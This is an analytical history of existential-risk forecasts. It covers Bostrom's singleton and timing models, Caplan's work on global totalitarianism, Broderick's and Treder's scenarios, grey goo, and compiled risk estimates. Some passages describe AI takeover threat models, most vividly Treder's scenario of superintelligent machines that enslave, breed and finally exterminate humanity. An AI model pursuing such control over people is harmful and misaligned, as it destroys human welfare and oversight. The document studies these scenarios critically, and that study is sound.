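Bostrom thought that people live well today partly because evolution hasn't caught up with modern conditions. For example, hardly any men donate sperm as often as they can, though doing so would give them more descendants. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, but uploaded minds could double their numbers within days. Even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light would add resources only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, so a population that kept doubling would soon outgrow them, and incomes would fall to subsistence.

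If competition lasts, small differences in efficiency are enough for one group to vastly outnumber another. Suppose half of all uploads keep their hobbies and the other half give them up and multiply 1% a year faster. After a thousand years, the hard workers outnumber the hobbyists by about 21,000 to one. The number of hobbyists may not have fallen, and could even have grown. They disappear only if the hard workers can take their resources or price them out of what they need, as Moravec expected robots to do to humans. Secure property rights might protect the hobbyists, but someone would have to enforce those rights against much more numerous and productive rivals.

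Bostrom's solution was a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a world government, but didn't have to be. A singleton could limit reproduction or change the rewards of competition, so that beings with the qualities we value prospered. Rival powers couldn't do this separately, because whichever one held its population back would lose ground to the others. Bostrom saw no strong reason to believe either that competition would ruin the future or that it wouldn't, but he argued that if it would, only a singleton could prevent it.

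The argument shows convincingly that freedom from tyranny is not enough to secure a good future. However, it requires an authority that controls who may reproduce for as long as competition is a danger, which could be forever. A singleton with bad values would be one of Bostrom's shrieks, with no rival power to correct it.

### Caplan on fear as a route to tyranny

Caplan, who taught at George Mason University, made this his main objection to world government. In "The totalitarian threat", his chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asked why the totalitarian states of the twentieth century hadn't lasted longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concluded that the weakness of the Soviet and Chinese regimes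 was succession. Khrushchev, Deng Xiaoping and Gorbachev had less taste for totalitarian rule than the men before them, and they reformed systems that their countries could still afford.

Officials also lost faith because they could see that people abroad were richer and happier. A regime could cut off contact, but it would then learn nothing from other countries and fall dangerously far behind them. A totalitarian world state would have no other countries to be compared with or fall behind, so it could let science and the economy stagnate. It would be safer if it did, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. North Korea suggests that a regime can survive for quite a long time even without ruling the world. One family has held power there for three generations, next to a rich and free South Korea.

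Caplan worried less than most writers about better surveillance, because dissidents had not brought down totalitarian regimes and police could keep a country in fear by jailing a few thousand people a year. He thought the main threat to these regimes came from secret doubters inside the party, whom brain scans or genetic tests might one day expose. A dictator who didn't age would also avoid the succession problem. But longer life was one of the things transhumanists most wanted, and Caplan thought it would be "madness" to make everyone die of old age to avert a small risk of tyranny. He proposed leaving individuals free to use the new technologies while watching governments closely.

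Caplan was most afraid of what people might do to escape other dangers. Countries already struggled to deal with pollution, epidemics and terrorism separately, and exaggerated fears of doomsday could persuade them to unite. He thought "unification itself" might be the greater threat. He admitted that a small chance of tyranny would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without drastic action, but he believed history supported moderation. Many countries that did nothing about poverty grew rich, while countries that waged total war on it often starved. This is weak evidence about extinction because, as Bostrom had pointed out in 2002, nobody can learn from an existential disaster the way a country can learn from a failed economic policy.

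Caplan argued more convincingly that a tyranny might be bad at preventing disasters. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and people under such regimes are afraid to report bad news. But Stalin got nuclear weapons very quickly once he made them his priority. A totalitarian world state might therefore deal well with the dangers it recognised but badly with others.

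Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand:

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic tests for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same tests, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Only one country remains | 25% |

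If a single world state carries a 25% risk and the total risk is 5%, Caplan can't have given the world more than about a 20% chance of becoming one country (20% × 25% = 5%). Yet he also wrote that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" means 60%, the total risk should be at least 15%. His claims could be consistent if he expected most world governments to leave separate countries in existence, but he didn't say so.

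Caplan's estimates also suggest how much a world state would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. He puts the risk of tyranny 24.9 percentage points higher if only one country remains than if the number of countries doesn't fall. If unification causes the whole difference, and lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction, uniting the world is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 25 points. Bostrom gave 25% as the minimum risk for all existential disasters together, so at that minimum even a world state that prevented them all would barely be worthwhile. Someone who considers tyranny half as bad as extinction would need a cut of about 12 points. Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

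Bostrom told Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than separate countries do. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but that nobody could escape to a freer country if it became totalitarian. Bostrom also thought that one country might use a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI to subdue the rest. Caplan doubted that it could keep the breakthrough to itself long enough to do so, although Gubrud and Brown had argued that a lead of hours or weeks could be decisive.

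When Caplan previewed the chapter on the website Econlib (2005), reader Herb Kahler argued that a carefully planned world constitution would be safer than an empire that arose by accident. He added that a would-be dictator would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for seizing power. Another reader replied that many governments already ignore their constitutional limits, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

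*Stable totalitarianism*, a later overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the danger a somewhat lower priority than the most urgent risks because several unlikely things would have to happen first. A regime would have to dominate much of the world and then make its position permanent. Caplan wasn't very worried either. He told readers of Econlib (2008) that if his chapter made them afraid for their own future, they were taking him too seriously. One reader pointed out that many people connected with the book hoped to live much longer than usual, which gave them a personal interest in the distant future.

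### What delay costs future generations

The same question of whose interests count largely determines how bad a delay is. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the people who might live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It contains about 10¹³ stars. A very advanced civilisation might get 10⁴² computer operations a second from the energy and matter around each one, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

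10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

people at a time. If each lives for a century, then every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Anyone who doubts that computers can be conscious can count biological humans instead. With ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make speed the top priority. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total, about as much as one extra percentage point of existential risk. Any realistic delay would be far shorter, so someone who wants as many good lives as possible should reduce the risk and hardly care about speed.

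In Bostrom's argument, a pause in research sacrifices very little as long as it ends. A pause of a thousand years would lose one millionth of a billion-year future. But if it had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss from that chance would be a hundred times larger. The argument therefore supports long delays but also gives a strong reason to fear the authority that enforces them. It also depends on counting people who may never exist, and someone who feels no obligation to create them has no reason to regard an empty galaxy as a loss.

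### What delay costs people alive now

Bostrom had raised the alternative in 2002, when he noted that a slow transition to posthumanity would come too late for nearly everyone then alive. In 2003 he called this view "person-affecting", because it counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. If no one alive today can live long enough to benefit from space colonisation, each of them would lose about forty years of life to extinction, a terrible disaster but of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease. If some of them might live for millions of years, they have an enormous stake both in humanity's survival and in speed, because they could die of old age while waiting for safety.

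Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turned this view into a mathematical model. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people alive now have forty years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, they would keep the death rate of healthy twenty-year-olds and live for another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching it now lengthens the average life if

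(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If medicine added only twenty years, so that the average was sixty, the limit would fall to 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while research makes AI safer. In his basic model, *p*₀ is the risk at the start, *r* is the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year, and *m*₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400. The best delay is

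*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. For a starting risk of 50%, it gives these results:

| Fall in the remaining risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Delays are longest when research reduces risk moderately fast. If research is very slow, people die waiting for almost no gain in safety, and if it is very fast, most of the gain comes early. If risk falls by 10% a year, the first year of waiting removes five percentage points. Once the risk has fallen to 19%, another year removes only about two points, and about 2% of people would miss a successful launch because they died while waiting.

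In a more detailed version, Bostrom supposes that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows as they solve the easier problems. The best plan is then usually to pause for a few months or years once the system is finished, and in some cases to hurry beforehand. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, a flexible plan is better than a fixed date. Effective treatments for ageing would justify a much longer wait, because fewer people would die during it.

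The basic model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant annual death rate of 1/40, so 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die in the first year. At 170,000 deaths a day, the true number is about 62 million, or 0.75%. An average of forty remaining years of life is reasonable, but most of the deaths come later, when today's young people are old. Using 0.75% in the formula lengthens the delay from 9.4 years to about twenty and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. The right answer is somewhere between these two results, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

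Bostrom's *x* also covers only extinction. He suggests that people could tolerate an even higher chance of a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, because it might not kill everyone. But surviving under such a machine could be worse than dying. Suppose the bad outcome is 1,400 years of enslavement, and each year of it is as bad as a year of free life is good. The condition becomes

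(1 − *x*) × 1,400 − *x* × 1,400 > 40,

and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 49%. Very long lives make a good future much better for people alive now, but they do the same for the length of a tyranny.

Bostrom considers tyranny a possible result of delay. A leading company can pause to do safety work, but only until a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last too long or push the work into military programmes. A worldwide prohibition would need strict enforcement, which might eventually lead to "some sort of global totalitarian system". With no country exempt, the prohibition could also become permanent, because people might keep choosing to wait.

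Yudkowsky has moved in the other direction. In 2000 he told Leitl that any system of coercion would only make matters worse. In their 2025 book, he and Soares call for governments to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, and they would accept a very long delay. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding AI up, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

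In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's says that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting standpoint all things considered. In a note introducing the paper online, he explains that he had also meant to analyse timing from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but had put it off and might never do it.

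## Broderick and Treder on stalled futures and enslavement by machines, 2000–2006

Bostrom and Caplan mostly worried that a powerful government would stop progress. Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic, considered a wider range of causes in *Tearing Toward the Spike* (2000), an essay that includes six futures without a Singularity. He thought all six improbable. The nanotechnology writer Mike Treder included separate scenarios for stagnation and enslavement by machines in *From Heaven to Doomsday* (2006), but he didn't say how likely either was.

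### Six futures without a Spike

Broderick's "Spike" is the Singularity, pictured as a line on a graph that turns almost vertical. His six futures have little in common except that it never happens:

- A catastrophe comes first.
- Nothing much changes.
- Technology improves, but slowly.
- AI reaches human level and stops there.
- The environment deteriorates.
- Security states suppress the research.

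He rated all six futures as of "low probability" unless a Luddite demagogue forced them on the world. But six low probabilities can add up to a high one: if each future has a 5% chance, the chance of one of them happening is 30%, and at 10% each it is 60%. The exception also matters, because nobody can tell from trends in computing whether people will follow a demagogue.

Broderick was confident because new techniques replace exhausted ones. A technique typically improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits. Computers kept getting faster anyway, because engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then chips that hold many transistors. The parts of a silicon chip can't shrink forever, but this shows only that engineers will eventually need something else.

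Alexander Chislenko, the émigré Goertzel knew as Sasha, distrusted this kind of extrapolation. In *Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a discussion by the novelist David Brin and others, he pointed out that people keep changing what they extrapolate. They plotted population until its growth slowed, then energy use until that slowed too, and then turned to space travel and computing. He thought people naturally focus on whatever is about to peak. He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

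Some transhumanists also doubted that AI would quickly surpass human level. Max More was sure that people would build human-level AI, but not that anything drastically more intelligent would immediately follow. Vinge had conceded that a very fast-thinking dog still can't play chess, and More added that a very fast human-like mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments. Chislenko wrote that if programmers could model an insect and then got computers a million times as powerful, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". Hanson argued that the easiest improvements come first, so each further gain in intelligence may be harder than the last.

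These are reasons to expect machine intelligence to improve more slowly, not to stop at exactly the human level, which has no special significance for a machine. Hanson agreed with Broderick about a complete halt. He saw no reason for progress to stop even without superintelligence, because groups of people already manage systems that none of them could manage alone.

### Blackford's objection

The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford objected that people often leave feasible projects undone. After 1972, for example, nobody walked on the Moon for more than half a century, although engineers knew how to get there. Airlines stopped flying Concorde in 2003 and had no supersonic aircraft to replace it.

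Suppose computing needs four more changes of technique before the Spike, and engineers have a 90% chance of finding each one in time. The chance of finding all four is 66%. If there is also only an 80% chance that someone will pay to develop each technique, the chance of completing all four changes falls to 27%.

Broderick could reply that only one company or country has to pay, and that faster computers, unlike Moon landings, earn money at every step. This is a good defence of his forecast for computing, but a weaker one for assemblers or uploading, which might take decades of expensive work before anyone had something to sell. Blackford's objection also allows for stagnation without a demagogue or a police state, as in Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, when customers stop buying faster chips.

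### Slavery and stagnation from free goods

By 2006 Broderick had become more worried. *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006) announces a series of essays from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, including one by Broderick and one by Treder, who had co-founded the centre. In his essay, *Cultural Dominants and Differential MNT Uptake* (2006), Broderick asked whether societies could absorb cheap molecular manufacturing without breaking up into petty states "where the principal currency is direct power over other humans".

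Broderick's model was Damon Knight's novel *A for Anything*, in which a device called the Gismo can copy anything, including people and other Gismos. Once everything is free, the economy collapses almost immediately. The government imposes martial law, which fails, and brutal men acquire slaves, whom they copy as the old ones wear out. Within half a century America is a feudal society in which nothing changes, because innovation seems pointless or intolerably disruptive. Broderick conceded that the Gismo breaks the laws of physics, but he thought machines that could make nearly anything from cheap materials could have the same effects, including what he called "stable stagnation".

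In this story people have a reason to keep slaves even though machines produce everything. An owner who can no longer stand out by having more things than the neighbours can still enjoy being obeyed. Technical success itself ends progress here, which does not happen in any of Broderick's six futures of 2000.

It is harder to see why the stagnation would last. Knight's America has many lords and no central authority to stop them from resuming research. A single lord could end the stagnation by doing so, and might get better weapons than the others.

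Broderick didn't expect every society to react as Knight's America does. Subjects of an authoritarian state might be too cowed to riot, and poorer societies might refuse the machines or share out their products within a tribe. He also tried to fit the question to a 300-year cycle of six cultural phases, which suggested that the West was probably entering a period of superstition and serious conflict. He wrote that he was proposing "no numerology", and he thought he could trace the cycle through at least three repetitions. That is very few for testing a six-phase pattern, especially when the person who devised it also decides which events belong to which phase.

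### Treder's seven futures

Treder wanted his readers to imagine several versions of the year 2100, choose the one they liked best and try to make it happen.

| Future | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | Opponents of science halt research | Famine, nuclear wars and a second Dark Age |
| Slow Growth | Computers reach a limit and the economy slumps | A world far better off than in 2006, but much later than necessary |
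| Extinction | War, disease, an asteroid, grey goo or some other disaster | No humans |
| Enslavement | Superintelligent machines take control | Machines breed and use people, and may later kill them |
| Status Quo | Superintelligent machines leave, or hold people back | Humans much as they are now |
| Uplift | People volunteer for enhancement from about 2030 | More than half the people on Earth are posthuman by 2100 |
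| Nirvana | Billions of people upload their minds | Only 1.5 billion humans still live on Earth |

Treder's Stagnation is roughly the exception that Broderick allowed for. In it, creationists, radical environmentalists and "educated technophobes" such as Francis Fukuyama halt research, and some countries jail or kill their scientists. Millions starve, billions are born into poverty, and economic crises lead to civil wars, regional wars and finally nuclear wars. By 2100 the world has gone back to something like the nineteenth century.

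This is a collapse rather than a standstill, and Treder doesn't explain why a halt to new research would cause famine. Farmers would still have the seeds, fertiliser and machinery they had before. The story is more plausible if the population keeps growing, or if fuel and good soil run short before anyone finds substitutes. Treder also stops at 2100 without saying whether science revives, so his Stagnation may not be permanent enough to count as one of Bostrom's crunches.

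In the nuclear war Vinge described a year later, humanity instead returns to the Stone Age and the survivors gradually die out. Neither writer estimated how many people would survive such a war or what they would have left to rebuild with, so their scenarios could end either way.

Treder found Slow Growth the hardest future to imagine. He quoted Kurzweil's opinion that halting progress is "essentially impossible". If true, this counts even more strongly against Stagnation. People in the Slow Growth future eventually live much better than people did in 2006, but Treder called the delay heartbreaking because billions would suffer and die unnecessarily in the meantime.

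In Treder's Status Quo scenario, a superintelligence departs for outer space or a virtual world and takes its knowledge with it. Treder thought humans would need centuries, if not millennia, to repeat what the machines had done in months. But people who had built one superintelligence could presumably build another in about the same time. The departure would bring lasting stagnation only if every later machine left too, or if the first one prevented people from building more. Treder does suggest that the machines might keep humans in a "maintenance" state by denying them the most dangerous knowledge. Humans would then be controlled as well as stalled, though treated much better than in his Enslavement scenario.

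Even his happiest future, Nirvana, depends on the disputed belief that people survive being uploaded. The uploaded people no longer need their bodies, which become fertiliser. Someone who thinks an upload is only a copy would conclude that billions of people had died.

### Enslavement that ends in extermination

Treder's Enslavement begins with engineers who build intelligent machines without a "conscience", a more sophisticated version of the rules against harming people that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. A superintelligence, or a network of them, decides that enslaving humanity is in its interest. People become "beasts of burden". The machines breed them like dogs for particular tasks and kill huge numbers of them, and suicide is common. Slaves secretly plot revolts, which probably fail because the machines keep getting more intelligent and powerful.

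If the machines one day lost interest in the Earth, they might leave people in peace, but Treder thought it "more likely" that they would exterminate humanity to prevent reprisals.

Treder doesn't explain why the machines would want slaves. Machines that surpass people at everything wouldn't need human labour. In a 2007 talk, Vinge suggested that wise machines might instead keep people as a backup, because human minds can work without massive connectivity. When someone asked how long machines would be clever enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it, he answered, "About four hours." But a backup wouldn't require billions of people, or any of the cruelty that Treder describes.

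The machines' fear of reprisals is also odd, because Treder says that they have "all the advantages", and in Status Quo he expects abandoned humans to need centuries to catch up. The best defence of his ending is that people might build a second superintelligence to pursue the first. If killing everyone took the machines almost no effort, even a small danger of that might be reason enough to do it.

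For Treder, enslavement is probably a stage on the way to something else, which affects how a forecaster should count it. Suppose enslavement has a 10% chance of happening, the machines then have a 50% chance of eventually losing interest in the Earth, and if they do, they have a 60% chance of killing everyone. The 10% divides into 5% for lasting enslavement, 3% for extinction and 2% for release. A forecaster interested only in the final outcome would count 3 of the 10 points as extinction, but one who also cares how people live before then would record the enslavement too, since it might last for centuries.

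### Why the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology stopped worrying about accidents

Treder included grey goo in his Extinction scenario and called it one of the scariest possibilities, but added that his centre thought it unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. The centre had changed its emphasis since April 2003, when its list of 11 significant risks included free-floating machines that could eat the biosphere if nobody stopped them, according to KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003). That December, the day after the *New York Times Magazine* ran an article on the subject, Treder told the extropians' e-mail list in *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003) that molecular manufacturing posed no risk of producing goo by accident.

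The centre's reasoning was about engineering. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, it lists five abilities that a goo machine would need in one small package:

1. Moving through the environment
2. Keeping out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals with a shell
3. Storing a complete set of plans and following them
4. Breaking down whatever it finds into simple ingredients
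5. Building new machines from those ingredients

A tabletop factory would have no need of most of these, and a machine that lacked any one of them couldn't become goo.

Chris Phoenix, the centre's director of research, and Eric Drexler developed the argument in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). They proposed using simple robot arms inside larger factories instead of swarms of free-floating assemblers. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*, an arm could do nothing once removed, like an unscrewed light bulb, and the factory, like a desktop printer, could not move around. Phoenix and Drexler also wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-copying machine.

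The centre's claim that there would be no accidental risk "at any point" is too strong, because the centre assumes that everybody will build the factories it recommends. Freitas and Merkle replied that somebody might still build an inefficient and unnecessary machine. The centre worried about irresponsible hobbyists, since plenty of people write computer viruses for no practical reason. Freitas and Merkle cite the journalist Clive Thompson, who visited an Austrian programmer in 2004. The programmer had put a virus-making program online for free, with a stern notice that spreading the resulting viruses was illegal. A designer of goo could be just as careless and leave the release to somebody else.

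Treder accepted part of this in 2006, when he wrote that people would probably someday invent machines that could copy themselves in the wild. But he and Phoenix expected worse trouble first. KurzweilAI's *Worse Than Gray Goo* quotes Phoenix as saying that humanity is "probably doomed" if amateurs can ever release dangerous goo. Before then, however, he expected arms races with weapons that would destroy things faster than goo and be easier to control, "hence easier to justify using".

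The safer factories would do nothing to prevent such a race. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* suggests that a tabletop factory could duplicate itself in an hour. If the number of factories doubled every hour, one would become about 17 million in a day, provided its owners could supply enough chemicals and power. Phoenix and Drexler had a good answer to the fear of runaway machines, but their design kept the rapid growth in production that had worried Gubrud.

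### What a list of scenarios can show about likelihood

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, told an audience of computer specialists that scenarios do not "cover the space of all surprises", and used four to mark out some extremes. He hoped that people who had thought about several futures would notice early signs of them and be more flexible than those who had bet on one. Scenarios can help in this way without probabilities. They can also suggest a connection that nobody had considered, as Knight's novel did for Broderick.

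The share of good scenarios on a list doesn't measure the odds of a good future. Two of Treder's seven futures are clearly good, so treating all seven as equally likely would give a 29% chance of a good future. If he had listed nuclear war, asteroids and goo separately instead of grouping them under Extinction, there would be nine futures and the chance would drop to 22%, even though the actual risks would be the same. Treder warned that his futures weren't equally likely, but he didn't rank them.

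The scenarios overlap, so a reader could not simply assign them probabilities that add up to 100 percent. Machines commit genocide in both Extinction and Enslavement, and nuclear wars occur in both Extinction and Stagnation. Treder expected the actual future to combine two or more scenarios.

An outcome's absence from a list is also weak evidence about its likelihood. Treder's seven futures do not include a lasting human dictatorship, but *Small Machines, Big Choices*, which he later wrote with Phoenix, lists "worldwide oppressive governance" among the dangers of molecular manufacturing. The same list includes a fast arms race leading to global war, to which *From Heaven to Doomsday* gives less space than it gives to grey goo. The essay's most memorable scenes are about slaves and runaway machines, but Treder's technical work gave more attention to weapons.

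Vivid details can also mislead. The full story in Enslavement can't be more probable than the bare claim that machines will rule people, because every added detail is one more thing that has to happen. Yet the breeding programmes, failed revolts and final massacre may make it more convincing to readers.

Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity*, avoids some of these problems by multiplying the probabilities of three successive steps: human-level AI arrives within a century, it leads to machines far more intelligent than people, and those machines transform the world. If someone gives these steps probabilities of 80%, 60% and 90%, each conditional on the step before, the Singularity has a 43% chance. The same figures give a 32% chance that AI reaches roughly human level and gets no further, which is too high to match Broderick's "low probability". To bring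 that down to 5%, a forecaster who still gave human-level AI an 80% chance would have to be about 94% sure that machines would go on to surpass people.

However, multiplying the probabilities of the steps doesn't make up for missing evidence about them. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether or when anyone could build things atom by atom in the way Drexler proposed. If the chance that assemblers will exist could reasonably be anything from 5% to 80%, and a disaster has a 10% chance of happening once they exist, its overall chance is between 0.5% and 8%.

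## The estimates on a common scale and against events up to 2026

Nielsen builds up an estimate in steps, but most of the early forecasters gave one overall figure, from Caplan's 5% to Yudkowsky's 70% or more. Each figure covers a different event over a different period. For comparison, the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting the century in 2003, and people at an Oxford conference in 2008 put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 19%.

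### Rees's even odds

Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote in *Our Final Century* that the odds were no better than 50-50 that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive to 2100. In Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, an interview about the book, he explained that he meant a 50% chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it "unlikely that everyone is going to be wiped out". The British edition's subtitle, *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, makes it easy to read the figure as a forecast of extinction.

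In 2009 Bostrom cited Rees as giving humanity no better than a 50% chance of surviving the century, and Verdoux listed the figure beside Leslie's 30%. Both treated Rees's estimate as one about human extinction, but it was about a disaster that most people might survive.

Rees (2003) had much the same worry as Joy. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, he warned that the new century's technology might threaten civilisation, and in the interview he said that a single person might soon be able to cause a catastrophe. He thought the danger of a full nuclear exchange had receded since the Cold War but could return with new superpowers. These are reasons for concern, but they don't justify an estimate of 50% rather than 20%. The Independent's reviewer, in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, found the number eye-catching but mostly guesswork. Tickell, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*,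 had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense".

### The Oxford survey of 2008

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal poll taken at a conference on such risks in July 2008. Participants, most of them academics, gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table shows the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
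|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnological accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

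Respondents' median estimate was 5% both for a superintelligence killing a billion people and for one killing everyone, so they apparently thought that a superintelligence able to kill a billion would go on to kill the rest. They expected most nuclear wars that killed a billion people to leave survivors. Like Bostrom in 2002, they worried far more about nanotechnological weapons than about accidents with nanotechnology.

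The war figure already includes nuclear war, so nuclear war should not be counted again. Treating the other seven causes as independent gives a combined extinction risk of about 16%. This is a few points below the overall estimate, which leaves room for asteroids, climate change and dangers nobody had thought of. Medians don't have to add up, so the agreement may be partly luck. Nearly two thirds of the listed risk came from nanotechnology and superintelligence, neither of which existed at the time.

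The same calculation for disasters that kill at least a billion people gives about 50%, or about 44% if nanotechnological weapons also count as war. That is close to Rees's estimate of 50% for a terrible disaster, which is compatible with the survey's 19% because the survey figure covers only disasters that leave no survivors.

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They don't say how many people answered. They left out blank answers, although some respondents may have meant zero by them, which would make the medians too high. People who attend a conference on catastrophe are probably also more worried than most. In 2012 *New Scientist* reversed the result and reported a 19% chance of surviving.

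A later tournament, described by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, tried to improve on a single round of guesses. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, including 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. The organisers asked about extinction from pathogens in a separate survey, for fear of spreading dangerous ideas. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median specialist put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups' estimates did not converge after months of argument. A good short-term record may be weak evidence of good judgement about the next eighty years, but the gap suggests that the 19% estimate depended heavily on who was at the conference.

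### Converting the estimates

If the danger is the same every year, a total risk *P* over *n* years implies a yearly risk of

*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

For Leslie, this is 1 − 0.7^(1/500), or about 0.07%. The table applies the formula to every estimate that has a deadline.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Estimate | Method | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Human extinction | Five centuries | 30% | Review of dangers and the Doomsday argument | 0.07% |
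| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Humanity doesn't "make it" | 2015, by inference | At least 70% | Forecasts of nanotechnology and AI | 7% |
| Kurzweil, quoted by Joy, 2000 | Humanity doesn't "make it through" | None | Below 50% | Personal judgement | – |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Any existential disaster | None | At least 25% | Review of dangers and indirect arguments | – |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Existential disaster before humanity can become posthuman | No fixed date | At least 20% | Personal judgement | – |
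| Rees, 2003 | Setback as bad as nuclear war | 2100 | At least 50% | Personal judgement | 0.7% |
| Caplan, 2008 | Start of a totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years | A thousand years | 5% | Historical comparison | 0.005% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human extinction | 2100 | 19% | Median of a conference poll | 0.2% |

Hanson's 1 in 10²⁰ isn't in the table because he offered it as a worst case and not as his own estimate.

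Leslie's 30% covers a much longer period than the survey's 19%. At his yearly rate, the risk over a century is only about 7%. Yudkowsky's yearly rate is about a hundred times Leslie's.

Yudkowsky's figure is also the least certain conversion. His 30% chance of success had no date, so the deadline comes from the next sentence of his post, where he expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. If the period ran to 2020, when he expected superhuman AI, the yearly risk would be 5.6%. If his 30% also allowed for the chance that an AI would treat people badly, the risk from war alone could be as low as 40%, or about 3% a year, which is still more than forty times Leslie's rate.

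None of these writers believed the danger was constant. Yudkowsky thought 2003 was the earliest a nanotechnological war could happen, and fitting the same 70% into the following twelve years raises the yearly rate to 9.5%. Leslie thought grey goo was two or three centuries away, so he presumably expected some of his risk to come late. A constant rate makes the headline figures comparable, and economists have also used one for convenience. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction to decide how much weight to give future benefits. That comes to 9.5% a century, between Leslie's figure and the survey's.

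Kurzweil's estimate can't go on this scale because he gave no time period for it. A 45% risk would be 1.2% a year over fifty years, or 0.12% a year over five hundred.

Bostrom gave no deadline for his 25% figure in 2002, and his later restatements differ on whether it has one. The longer version of *The Future of Humanity* sets none, but in a shorter version for a 2009 reference book, Bostrom wrote that an estimate below 25% "in this century" would be misguided. Verdoux therefore had some basis for applying the figure to a hundred years. If Bostrom did mean this century, the yearly risk is at least 0.3%, slightly above the survey's. Without a deadline, the figure can't be converted to a yearly risk.

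### Why extinction got most of the numbers

Half the rows in the table mainly concern human survival, only Caplan's concerns a controlled future alone, and none concerns stagnation alone. Bostrom called crunches "much smaller" in probability than bangs, and shrieks "substantial". Broderick gave his six stalled futures a "low probability". Joy wrote of "many horrid outcomes" without saying how likely they were, and Treder didn't rank his scenarios. The categories overlap in places. Yudkowsky called people's treatment by superhuman minds "a fifty-fifty coinflip", which covers enslavement as well as death. The legal scholar Richard Posner rated the risk of catastrophe in his 2004 book merely "significant".

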